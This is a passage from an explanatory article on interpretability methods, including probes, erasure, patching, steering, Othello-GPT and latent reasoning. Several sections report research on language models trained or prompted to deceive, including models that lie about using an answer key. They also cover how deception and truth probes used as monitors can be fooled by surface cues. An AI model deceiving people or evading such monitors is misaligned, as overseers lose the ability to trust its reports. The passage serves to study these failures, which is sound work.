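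Results varied considerably across the seven models. Layer 1 contributed 44% of the gains for common parts of speech in the Finnish model and none in the German and Turkish ones. The models differ in their training data as well as their language, so Kunz and Kuhlmann did not try to explain the variation.

A gain also shows the step at which a property becomes readable, but the network may do most of the computation at another step. For a linear probe on the XOR network, the gain for parity is zero at layer 1 and complete at layer 2, even though layer 1 performs two of the three XOR operations.

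The study supports one part of Hewitt and colleagues' result and complicates another. Conditioning on the word embedding again moved the best layer deeper, from 3.6 to 7.3 for common parts of speech and from 6.1 to 7.6 for less common ones. But in five of the seven models, conditional scores fell more steeply towards the end of the network for less common roles than for common ones, while the Czech and Turkish models showed the reverse. If deep layers mainly preserved what context adds, one would expect the less common roles to hold up best.

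### How much there was to gain

A small gain may mean that the layer added little or that there was little left to add. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing every probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the property, and the ceiling is how well the full input predicts it. The space between them is the headroom, and the score of interest is the share of it that the probe recovers:

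share = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on transformers that learned to combine the results of several artificial studies. Each study consisted of an estimate and its sampling variance, a measure of its random error. The true effects also varied from study to study by a hidden amount, which the model had to infer from the scatter of the estimates to weight the studies correctly. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight, and the simple inputs were the sampling variances.

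On familiar data, the probe on the largest model had an R² of 0.64, with a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.82, so it recovered 78% of the headroom between them. When Garg changed the data so that sampling variance dominated, the R² fell to 0.40, but the floor rose to 0.09 and the ceiling dropped to 0.47, so the probe recovered 82% of the headroom. Judged by conditional probing alone, the representation would have seemed to deteriorate, because the gain from adding the activations roughly halved, from 0.58 to 0.31 with linear probes. But the gain available to a linear probe had also roughly halved, from 0.62 to 0.33.

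This criticism doesn't change Hewitt and colleagues' ranking of layers, because they compared every layer on the same text with the same baseline, which left each layer the same room for improvement. But Kunz and Kuhlmann's baseline changes with each layer. Once the first layers have raised accuracy, later ones have less left to improve, which probably explains some of the early layers' dominance.

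In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked parts of speech and 11 other properties as two Pythia models trained. They corrected for word identity by subtracting the score on randomly labelled words, so their study doesn't directly retest either result.

Garg also rechecked four well-known claims about what language models represent, which concern geography, the Othello board, truth and user demographics. Some held up against a floor computed from the input text, while the text itself largely explained others. With real data, researchers can only estimate the ceiling, and too low an estimate makes the probe look better than it is.

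### Changing the cue or the concept

Conditional probing requires listing every cue in advance, which researchers often can't do. They can instead train a probe on one surface form and test it on another, as with the cartoon scenes in two styles. A more precise test changes either the cue or the concept and holds the other fixed. The output of a probe for the concept should change to match the concept and stay the same when only the cue changes.

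In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) call the two levels of evidence weak and strong decodability. A property is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on new examples that resemble the training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still predicts it correctly after someone changes the inputs the property depends on.

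The study used π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images, the arm's state and a written instruction. The property was the fraction of a task's time remaining, which is 1 at the start and close to 0 at the end. The data came from 5,000 simulated demonstrations of ten tasks, such as putting a named fruit on a plate.

A linear probe on layer 0 had an R² of 0.95. The instruction was then changed from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", with everything else kept the same. An arm that is moving a pear makes no progress towards placing an apple, so the correct output was now about 1 throughout. The probe's output hardly changed, so it apparently depended on the images and not on the instruction.

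The probe's position in the network helps explain this. Layer 0, in Bhardwaj and colleagues' notation, comes before the first block's attention. The probe reads an average over all tokens, which at that point is the sum of an image part and a text part. A linear probe can shift its estimate by a fixed amount for each instruction, but it can't detect whether the instruction matches what the arm is doing.

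Bhardwaj and colleagues next trained a probe at layer 10 on both original and altered instructions, labelling every altered one as no progress. The probe's output stayed near 1 when the noun was wrong and followed the arm's progress when the noun was right. Its R² on ordinary demonstrations was only 0.33. They then repeated the training at every layer. Probes at layers 0 to 4 did not respond to the instruction. The response appeared around layers 5 and 6 and lasted until the final layer, where it declined.

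The layer-10 result is weaker evidence than the definition of strong decodability requires. The probe's training data included altered instructions, all with the same label, so the probe may detect only that the instruction and the movement don't match. Measuring true progress on the altered task would require new demonstrations.

The robot's behaviour makes the layer-0 result less surprising. In ten trials of the fruit task, the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction, but the arm still reached for the original one every time.

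Transfer between tasks was also uneven. Probes trained on one task had an average R² of about 0.05 on the other nine. Training on three tasks raised the average to about 0.37, and adding more tasks raised it little further. The best combination of eight tasks reached about 0.85, so a researcher who reported only one set of training tasks could reach very different conclusions depending on the set.

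### Truth and its wording

A statement's truth depends on its meaning and on the world, but the statements used to train truth probes often follow a few simple templates. Negating a statement changes its truth but keeps most of its words. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) used negation to test probes trained on simple factual statements.

The scores in this and the following studies are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On statements without "not", the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, so they consistently ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way generalised well to negated statements.

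A probe that detected only whether words such as "Paris" and "France" belong together would produce the same reversal. The early layers may not yet have combined that association with "not". If the researchers had tested only plain statements, every layer from the fourth on would have looked equally good.

Truth probes can also generalize to more complicated sentences. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on statements joined by "and", and somewhat less well on those joined by "or". The failures with negation therefore don't show that truth probes only ever read the wording.

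A probe may fail to transfer to a new wording because it learned a cue instead of truth, or because the model doesn't represent truth in that wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to isolate the second possibility by training a new probe for each wording. They rewrote statements with typos, negation or the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the text a low probability.

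Linear and nonlinear probes on Llama 3.1 8B both had AUCs of at least 0.96 on simple true and false statements in their original form. Their scores fell as the text became less familiar, and so did those of a method that asks the model whether a statement is true and uses the probabilities of its answers. The decline occurred in all four model families and on all four datasets. It was steepest on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where it also affected questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

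This decline can't be explained by probes relying on the old wording, because every probe was trained on the new wording. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth depend on a text's superficial resemblance to the models' training data. But some of the changes may also have damaged the meaning, since heavy typos can make a statement ambiguous and machine translation can introduce errors. The results show that truth is harder to read in unfamiliar text, but not that probes on familiar text detect wording instead of truth.

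Deception probes can also respond to cues that often accompany deception rather than to deception itself. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran two published deception probes on honest texts that contained features typical of deceptive settings, which can include high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters and role-play. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 deception probes, far more than the training data or the choice of layer did.

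*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results with larger models. In one test, models answered questions with an answer key available and then had to say whether they would have given the same answer without it. On the larger models, one type of probe detected 53% to 97% of the lies and wrongly flagged 0% to 7% of the honest answers.

Every probe had a higher AUC when the models' written reasoning was left in the text than when it was removed. But the reasoning mentioned the hint in 98% to 100% of deceptive cases and only 60% to 74% of honest ones, so some of the improvement may have come from detecting that mention.

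### When the local features determine the concept

Someone might object that a concept can't be read apart from the local features beneath it. The words of a sentence determine each word's grammatical role, and the four input bits determine the parity, so removing everything the local features predict should leave nothing to read.

The objection is correct for a decoder without limits, because if Y is a function of B, then H(Y | B) is zero and no layer can reduce it further. But the baseline may not help a limited decoder predict the concept, even when it determines the concept. In the next table, the baseline is all four input bits and the concept is the parity.

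| Decoder | Uncertainty left by the input bits | Gain from adding layer 1 | Gain from adding layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Weighted sums and products of pairs | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Any function | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Adding layer 1 to the local features doesn't help a linear probe predict the parity, but it gives a decoder that can multiply pairs of inputs the full bit. Whether a layer represents a concept beyond its local features therefore depends on the decoder, and a claim that it does is incomplete without specifying which one. The answer also depends on the baseline. If the baseline includes only x1, x2 and x3, even an unlimited decoder can't predict the parity from it, so layer 1 adds a full bit for that decoder.

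The data also limit how well a concept can be read apart from a local cue. Suppose the concept and the cue each take two equally likely values. If they agree in 90% of the examples, the cue leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the concept, so no layer can add more than 0.47 bits to what the cue already tells us. The remaining uncertainty falls to 0.08 bits at 99% agreement and to zero at 100%, where no decoder can separate the two labels.

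*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily this can happen with truth probes. In a simple game, the prompt contains a secret bit, and someone claiming to be an ally or a rival asks the model for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Two letters, chosen afresh each time, stand for the two possible answers, so a probe can't succeed by reading the output letter.

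With allies, the true bit always equals the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on allies might be reading either one. With rivals, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUC for the answer the game calls for is one minus its AUC for the true bit.

Jayabahu trained the language model Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered every rival in the test falsely. At the last layer, a probe trained only on allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth with rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's result doesn't show that the model had erased or hidden the truth. The mixed training data had about twice as many examples, so Jayabahu doesn't attribute the whole improvement to separating the labels.

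The truth in this game is the XOR of the prescribed answer and whether the speaker is a rival. If the last layer stored only those two facts, each along its own direction, no linear probe could read the truth correctly for both kinds of speaker. The mixed probe succeeds, so the layer must make the true bit readable in some other way, perhaps by retaining a copy from the prompt.

Retraining a probe for each condition can mislead in a similar way. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, a new probe trained on trials with allies had an AUC of 0.080 on trials with rivals, while a probe trained under another wording and reused unchanged had an AUC of 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both probes were perfectly accurate on allies, so testing them on more allies could not have shown which one tracked the truth.

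## Whether the network uses the property and carries it forward

Retraining a probe can change whether a layer seems to contain the truth, as Jayabahu's game shows, but it cannot show that the network relies on what the probe reads. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey philosophical theories of mental representation and treat carrying information about the world and affecting behaviour as separate conditions. To test for an effect on behaviour, researchers alter the activations partway through a run and check what happens to the output.

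### Erasing a property

One kind of alteration removes the property and leaves the rest of the layer as it was. Let h be the activation vector minus the layer's average vector. The procedure is:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, and let w be its weight vector, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove the part of each activation vector that lies along w, which gives h′ = h − (w·h)w.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors. If it still predicts the property, remove its direction as well, and repeat until linear probes do no better than guessing.
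4. Run the remaining layers on the altered activations and compare the output with the original.
5. Do the same with an equal number of random directions, because removing any directions may do some damage.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues published this kind of test in 2021 under the name amnesic probing. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), the 2021 study found that how well a probe reads a property need not correlate with how much the network's task depends on it. Marc Canby and colleagues later added that an erasure should be complete, so that none of the property remains, and selective, so that it leaves unrelated information alone.

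The XOR network shows why it is difficult to remove a property completely. The network outputs the parity, which it computes from layer 1, but no linear probe on that layer can predict the parity better than chance. The procedure therefore stops before removing anything, and the output stays the same. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use that layer's information about parity.

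Erasing *a* from the same layer works as intended. It replaces *a* with its average, ½, and the formula for the next layer then gives ½ for every input. This shows that the network uses *a*. But layer 1 never produces ½, so the test puts the network in a state that doesn't occur in normal operation.

### Patching in a value from another run

Patching avoids part of this problem by taking the new value from a real run. To test where a model stores whether the subject is singular or plural, a researcher might run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" and save the activations from the second run at one layer and position. The researcher then repeats the first run, replaces the activations at that location with the saved ones, and lets the remaining layers continue.

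If the predicted verb changes from "are" to "is", the patched activations contain something that determines the verb's number. This is more specific evidence than a drop in accuracy after an erasure, which can have many causes. A patch is unlikely to produce the correct verb for the other sentence by accident.

Researchers also use patching to repair a run that they have deliberately spoiled by changing one word or number in the input. They replace one activation with its value from the correct run and calculate

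recovery = (accuracy with the patch − accuracy when spoiled) / (accuracy when correct − accuracy when spoiled)

A recovery of 1 means that this single replacement restores everything.

A third method, steering, adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, found directions for relations such as "above" and "left" in a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. They added these directions and counted a trial as successful if the output contained the intended relation. They conclude that the model uses the directions to represent space. However, a direction that only made the word "above" more likely would pass the same test, so what a steering experiment shows depends heavily on the outcome it measures.

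### Features a probe weights and features that move the output

Even if removing a probe's whole direction changes the output, the components that most influence the probe may have little influence on the network. Tiwari and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they told to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively. Their probe was a direction in layer 20 that separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

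To divide the activations into components, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

h ≈ f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …

Here the list had 16,384 directions dᵢ, called features, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i for a given input. The probe's output is roughly the sum of the terms fᵢ(w·dᵢ), so Tiwari and colleagues first ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They made a second ranking by calculating how much a small change in each fᵢ would alter the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False".

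The two rankings had little in common. They shared 12 of their top 100 features, compared with 0.61 expected by chance, and their rank correlation was 0.10. The researchers then subtracted sets of 16 features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False". They repeated this with five random seeds.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
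|---|---|---|
| Chosen by their contribution to the probe's reading, including how strongly they are active | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in output sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing features that were high in both rankings flipped twice as many answers as removing those most closely aligned with the probe, and it changed the probe's own reading far less. Removing a larger set of 54 shared features flipped 27% of the answers. The gap between the two groups was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers, and removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%.

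The table shows a less sharp split between decodability and causality than the title *Decodability is Not Causality* suggests. The most effective set of features came from a selection that used only the probe and how active each feature was, with no information about the model's answers. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers. So this probe found something the model uses, but its largest weights were a poor guide to which features carry the effect. The second ranking was an equally poor guide when used alone, probably because it predicts the effect of small changes, while the experiment removed features completely.

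In a separate count of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features flipped 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so the intervention controlled the output without making the model more honest. All these results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

### A board that the network never saw

The best-known test of whether a network uses a property involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board, not on any simple local feature of the previous move.

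In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves such as "F5, D6, C3". The model was not given the rules or pictures of the board, and its 60 tokens were just names for squares. Most of the experiments used 20 million games of random legal moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) notes that the model is therefore trained to predict which moves are legal, unlike systems such as AlphaZero, which learn to win.

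On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, Li, Hopkins and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the training data. A model trained on the remaining games still made errors only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes with one hidden layer to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong. Always guessing "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time.

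| Layer | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 12.8% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 9.5% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 9.8% | 26.0% |
| 7 | 1.7% | 11.4% | 26.2% |
| 8 | 4.6% | 12.4% | 26.4% |

Linear probes for the same three categories were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nanda and colleagues later trained probes to identify whose disc it is, and those were wrong less often.

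To test whether the model uses the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited one square at a time. Suppose a white disc stands on E6. If it were black, a different set of moves would be legal. They took the activation vector x at the last move and adjusted it in small steps until the probe reported the altered board B′:

x′ = x − α · (gradient of the probe's error on B′ with respect to x)

To edit a layer, the researchers used the procedure that normally trains a probe, but kept the probe's weights fixed and changed the activations instead. They then computed the next layer, edited that too, and continued to the end of the network. They compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, and report that such edits can control the model's predictions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that changing the activations along the directions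 of linear probes also alters the model's behaviour.

This result is more convincing than a count of the word "above" in an output, because the edit targets the colour of the disc on E6 and the test covers other squares, where moves become legal or illegal. A direction that only raised the score of one move would not produce the right set of moves for many different edits.

### One rule or many

An accurate and usable board doesn't reveal how the model works it out. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes the game with two functions. An update rule U takes a move and the current board and gives the next board, and a validation rule V takes a board and gives the legal moves:

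Bₜ = U(mₜ, Bₜ₋₁)

legal moves = V(Bₜ)

An ordinary program would apply U once per move, each time to the result of the previous update. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game, because a game has up to 60 moves and the model has only eight layers for the chain of updates to pass through. It has to combine the effects of many moves in parallel.

Several studies suggest that OthelloGPT tracks the board with many narrow rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises two of these studies. In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), Jennifer Lin and colleagues reported a neuron that becomes active after a particular kind of trapping move and updates the model's representation of the trapped discs. Singh and colleagues described individual MLP neurons as activating when any of several board conditions is met, and found that neurons for the trapping rule were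 concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

What the model learned also depends on its training games. Cao and colleagues cite work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games. When two different openings led to the same board, this version sometimes predicted a move after one opening but not after the other. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games did not treat identical boards differently in this way. This may be because expert games cover far fewer situations, so rules that work only in familiar positions are enough to predict them.

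Even the version trained on random games gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability of these moves grows during a game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The error rate of 0.01% is lower because it counts only the single most likely move. They also trained linear probes that distinguish legal from illegal moves at layer 5, but did not establish whether changing the activations along the probes' directions would make the model play illegal moves.

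Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples. This makes it less likely that the board representation is a quirk of one architecture. It doesn't show whether the models compute the board by a general method, since a large enough collection of narrow rules could be just as accurate on ordinary games.

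### What it means for a property to be carried

If probes read the same property from layers 10 and 20, the probes can't show whether the network carried it forward from layer 10 or computed it again at layer 20.

Two variants of the XOR network illustrate this. In both, layer 1 stores *a* and also passes on x1 and x2. In the first variant, layer 2 copies *a* from layer 1. In the second, layer 2 ignores the stored value and computes x1 XOR x2 again. For an input with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, all the readings are the same until someone changes *a* at layer 1 from 1 to 0:

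| Network | *a* at layer 1 | *a* at layer 2 | *a* at layer 2 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Computes it again | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first network carries the property. In a large network there may be several routes between the two layers, so a full test has three steps:

1. Record what a probe at the later layer reads in an ordinary run.
2. Change the property at the earlier layer and record how far the later reading moves. Call this the total effect.
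3. Make the same change again, but hold everything that travels along the suspected route at its original value. Record the effect that remains.

The share that depends on the route is then

share = 1 − (effect with the route blocked) / (total effect)

If the later reading drops from 0.9 to 0.1 after the change, but only to 0.7 with one attention head blocked, that head accounts for 75% of the effect. The shares of different routes don't have to add up to 100%, because two heads may carry the same information and either may be enough alone.

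Because contributions to a transformer's residual stream persist, a reading from a later layer at the same position may reflect the change even if no layer in between uses the property. The test is more informative when the property moves to another position, because only attention can carry it there.

In Othello-GPT, by contrast, later layers evidently don't rely only on the board that the previous layer stored at the last position. Li, Hopkins and colleagues expected an edit to the stored board at a single layer to have little effect, because attention keeps bringing in information from earlier moves, whose activations still reflect the original board. They also found that later layers partly corrected their edits, so they repeated the edit at every layer up to the last. The edits are good evidence that the model uses the board, but overwriting it at each layer makes it hard to tell how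 much of it one layer passes to the next.

### A computation that factors through a representation

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn these ideas into a formal criterion. They divide the network at one layer. The function f₁ covers everything up to that layer and f₂ everything after it, so the output for an input x is f₂(f₁(x)). Two more conditions connect the activations to the world:

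g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w)

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

Applied to Othello, the symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning in Othello |
|---|---|
| w | The game being played |
| α | Writing the game down as a list of moves |
| z = f₁(α(w)) | The activations at the chosen layer |
| g | The probe that reads the board |
| φ₁ | The function from the game to its current board |
| h | The step that extracts the predicted legal moves from the output |
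| φ₂ | The rule that determines the legal moves from a board |

The first condition is that the probe recovers the true board. The second is that applying the rules of Othello to the probe's reading predicts what the rest of the network outputs. If both hold, the computation factors through the board, because the relevant part of the output depends on the activations only through what the probe reads. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect real networks to satisfy such conditions only approximately.

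Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A representation counts as learned only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same result. In Othello, the colour of a disc meets this condition for linear functions, but whether a square is occupied does not, because a linear function can check whether the square appears in the list of moves. A representation counts as emergent only if no simple function of the output gives it either. This excludes the representation of sentiment in the middle layers of a sentiment classifier, because the classifier is trained to output sentiment. The functions g and φ₁ must also come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear functions for g.

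A representation can meet the criterion by determining only one aspect of the output. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found that a network trained to predict the next character had a neuron that tracked the sentiment of product reviews. When they fixed the neuron at one value, the network wrote negative text, and at another value it wrote positive text. The neuron determines the sentiment of the text but not the next character, and h can be chosen to pick out sentiment.

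The same equation can define what it means for the network to carry a property forward. Let f₂ stop at layer 20 instead of the output, and let h be a probe that reads the property there. The network carries the property from layer 10 to layer 20 if the readings at the two layers are equal for all relevant activations z, including altered ones.

The altered activations are essential because a layer could hold two copies of the board, with later layers reading only the second. The two copies agree on every real game, so a probe on the unused first copy would satisfy both conditions. The difference appears only when someone changes one copy but not the other. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore recommend testing the second condition on activations that no input produces.

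### Swapping states between two calculations

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) comes close to fully testing whether a network carries a property forward. It studies CODI, a method for training a model to reason in vectors instead of words. Before answering, the model takes six latent steps, and the vector from each step becomes the input to the next.

Their model was a small transformer with three layers. It received three numbers and had to compute

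s2 = x1·x2 + 1 (mod 50)

s3 = s2·x3 + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. The answer is s3, and s2 is an intermediate result that the input doesn't state. For the numbers 7, 3 and 4, s2 is 22 and s3 is 39. A linear probe could read s2 almost perfectly at all six latent steps, as well as at the marker that precedes them.

For the swap, Liang and Pan paired problems that have the same x3 but different values of s2. In one example, the second problem has the numbers 5, 6 and 4, which give s2 = 31 and s3 = 25. They ran the first problem, replaced the activations at one position with those from the second, and checked whether the answer changed from 39 to 25.

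A separate experiment blocked the attention links between the final answer position and both the markers and the latent steps. With all of them blocked, accuracy on problems that the model normally solved fell from 100% to 3.8%. The links were then opened one at a time.

| Position | Swap gives the second problem's answer | Accuracy with only this link open |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the latent steps | 90.1% | 4.9% |
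| Latent step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent step 6 | About 0% | 28% |
| Marker after the latent steps | About 0% | 4% |

Swaps at the third step still affected about half of the examples. At the fifth, they almost never produced the second problem's answer, although a probe could read s2 there just as well as at earlier steps. A property can therefore be readable at six consecutive steps but strongly affect the answer at only the first few.

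Together, the two columns are evidence that the network carries s2 forward. A swap at the first marker nearly always changes the answer, but the answer position can make almost no use of a direct link to that marker, so the information must reach the answer through the latent steps. The original x1 and x2 were still in the prompt, so the swap would have failed if the latent steps had recalculated s2 from them. However, the experiment measured only the final answer, so it doesn't show whether a probe at the later steps would have read the new value of s2.

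The third number, x3, bypasses the latent steps. When Liang and Pan corrupted x3, patching the latent steps recovered none of the lost accuracy, while patching the answer position after the second layer recovered all of it. Attention patterns also suggest that the answer position gets x3 directly from the prompt and combines it with s2.

In problems with four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. Liang and Pan explain this by the arithmetic, which is done modulo 50. Multiplying by a number that shares a factor with 50 merges different states. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves only 5 possible results. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 merge states, so the model can often ignore what came before. With the prime modulus 41, no multiplier merges states, and the answer depends on every earlier number. Accuracy dropped sharply in this case, and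 even the last intermediate result was no longer readable in the latent steps.

Larger models don't seem to pass information strictly from one latent step to the next either. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested CODI and a similar method, Coconut, on three language models with up to 4 billion parameters. The researchers changed one step and measured how much this altered the correct answer's probabilities, as decoded from a later step. When models wrote their reasoning in words, each step mainly influenced the next one. In the latent models, the strongest influences often skipped steps, and in Coconut they often went directly from an early step to the last.

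This measure covers any influence on the answer, so it doesn't identify which property travelled along a link. The published graphs also show only the strongest outgoing link from each step. Even so, the graphs make it risky to assume that a property readable at steps 2, 3 and 4 passed through those steps in that order.

### What else an intervention changes

A swap may move more than the researcher intends. Liang and Pan replaced the entire vector at a position, so anything else stored there, such as x1 and x2, moved along with s2. If the model kept x1 and x2 at the first marker and computed s2 only later, the swap would give the same result.

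A swap might even transfer a finished answer instead of just s2. This is unlikely, because Liang and Pan found that x3 is not readable in the latent steps, but pairs of problems with different values of x3 would test it directly. If the second problem were 5, 6 and 9, its answer would be 30. Moving only s2 = 31 into the first problem, where x3 is 4, should give 25, which is neither problem's original answer. A model that produced 25 would have combined the imported s2 with the first problem's x3.

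To separate s2 from x1 and x2, a researcher has to move only part of the vector. If P is the projection onto the directions thought to store s2, and hA and hB are the activations from the two problems, the replacement is

h′ = hA + P(hB − hA)

This leaves the rest of hA alone, but the result depends on whether P covers the right directions.

Conversely, a property can seem unused because the network has another source for it. Hu and colleagues' point that attention heads can make up for one another applies here too. For example, swapping the fifth latent step hardly ever produced the second problem's answer, but when that step was the only link available, the model solved 47% of the problems. The network can therefore use the late copy of s2, but it normally depends on earlier ones. Intervening in several places at once can reveal such backups, but it disturbs the network more.

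Edited activations may also be unlike any that the network normally produces. The output may then change because the later layers receive unfamiliar activations, not because they have lost the property. This problem affects erasure and steering more than patching, but a patched run can also combine activations that never normally occur together.

To guard against this, Tiwari and colleagues confirmed that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, that removing the 16 shared features took away only 5.7% of the vector's length on average, and that removing random features had almost no effect. Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe took away a larger part of the vector, 13.9%, but flipped fewer answers, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the result.

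No precaution removes the problem completely. To find out which of two copies of a property the network uses, an experimenter has to make them differ. If they always match in real runs, every such test has to use unnatural activations. The best evidence combines an edit that stays close to ordinary activations with a precise prediction of the output.

### When almost any algorithm fits

The researcher also has a great deal of freedom in choosing which part of the activations to swap. In causal abstraction, the general theory behind these tests, the researcher compares a network with a proposed algorithm that has named intermediate variables. The researcher looks for a reversible function, called an alignment map, that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. Each variable is assigned some of these coordinates.

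The test converts the activations from two runs, swaps the coordinates for one variable, converts them back and runs the rest of the network. It succeeds if the output matches the algorithm's output under the same swap. If the map is linear, this procedure is the partial swap with P.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, one exists that passes this test perfectly for any algorithm and any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

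- The possible inputs are countable, as texts of finite length are.
- No two inputs give the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations exist that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match them with the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each input produces unique activations, a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table that assigns values of the algorithm's variables to each input's activations. When an exchange creates a new combination of values, the reverse map can send it to activations that happen to produce the required output, even if the network never computes the variables. Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity proof makes the second assumption plausible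 for ordinary transformers, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the third can fail.

Their experiments show that this also happens in practice. In one task, a language model reads a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. A nonlinear map aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained Pythia models. It could also align the algorithm with small trained models that had not learned the task, so even the fifth assumption was unnecessary in practice.

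The success of linear maps followed the model's own progress much more closely. Sutter and colleagues tracked a Pythia model with 410 million parameters that began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The linear map came close to a perfect alignment only once the model had finished training. In another task, comparing pairs of vectors, linear maps worked less well at a small network's third layer than at earlier ones. More flexible maps removed this difference, so they no longer indicated where the network stored the variables.

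Restricting the map therefore makes it possible for the test to fail again, but it relies on an assumption about how networks store information that may be wrong. For example, a linear map could miss a variable that the network uses but stores along a curve. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

Testing the map on new inputs is another safeguard, because the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the nonlinear map did poorly on the test sentences. Linear maps need the same check, since some of them scored higher than the network itself did on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task by itself.

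## Whether an answer can be readable before the steps it depends on

In one language model, on questions that take four factual steps, the answer tended to become readable at a shallower layer than the first step. This is unexpected because a network that works out an answer from an intermediate result needs that result first, so the steps should become readable in order from shallow to deep layers.

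Consider the prompt "The capital of the country whose citizen wrote *Don Quixote* is on the continent of". Completing it takes four facts:

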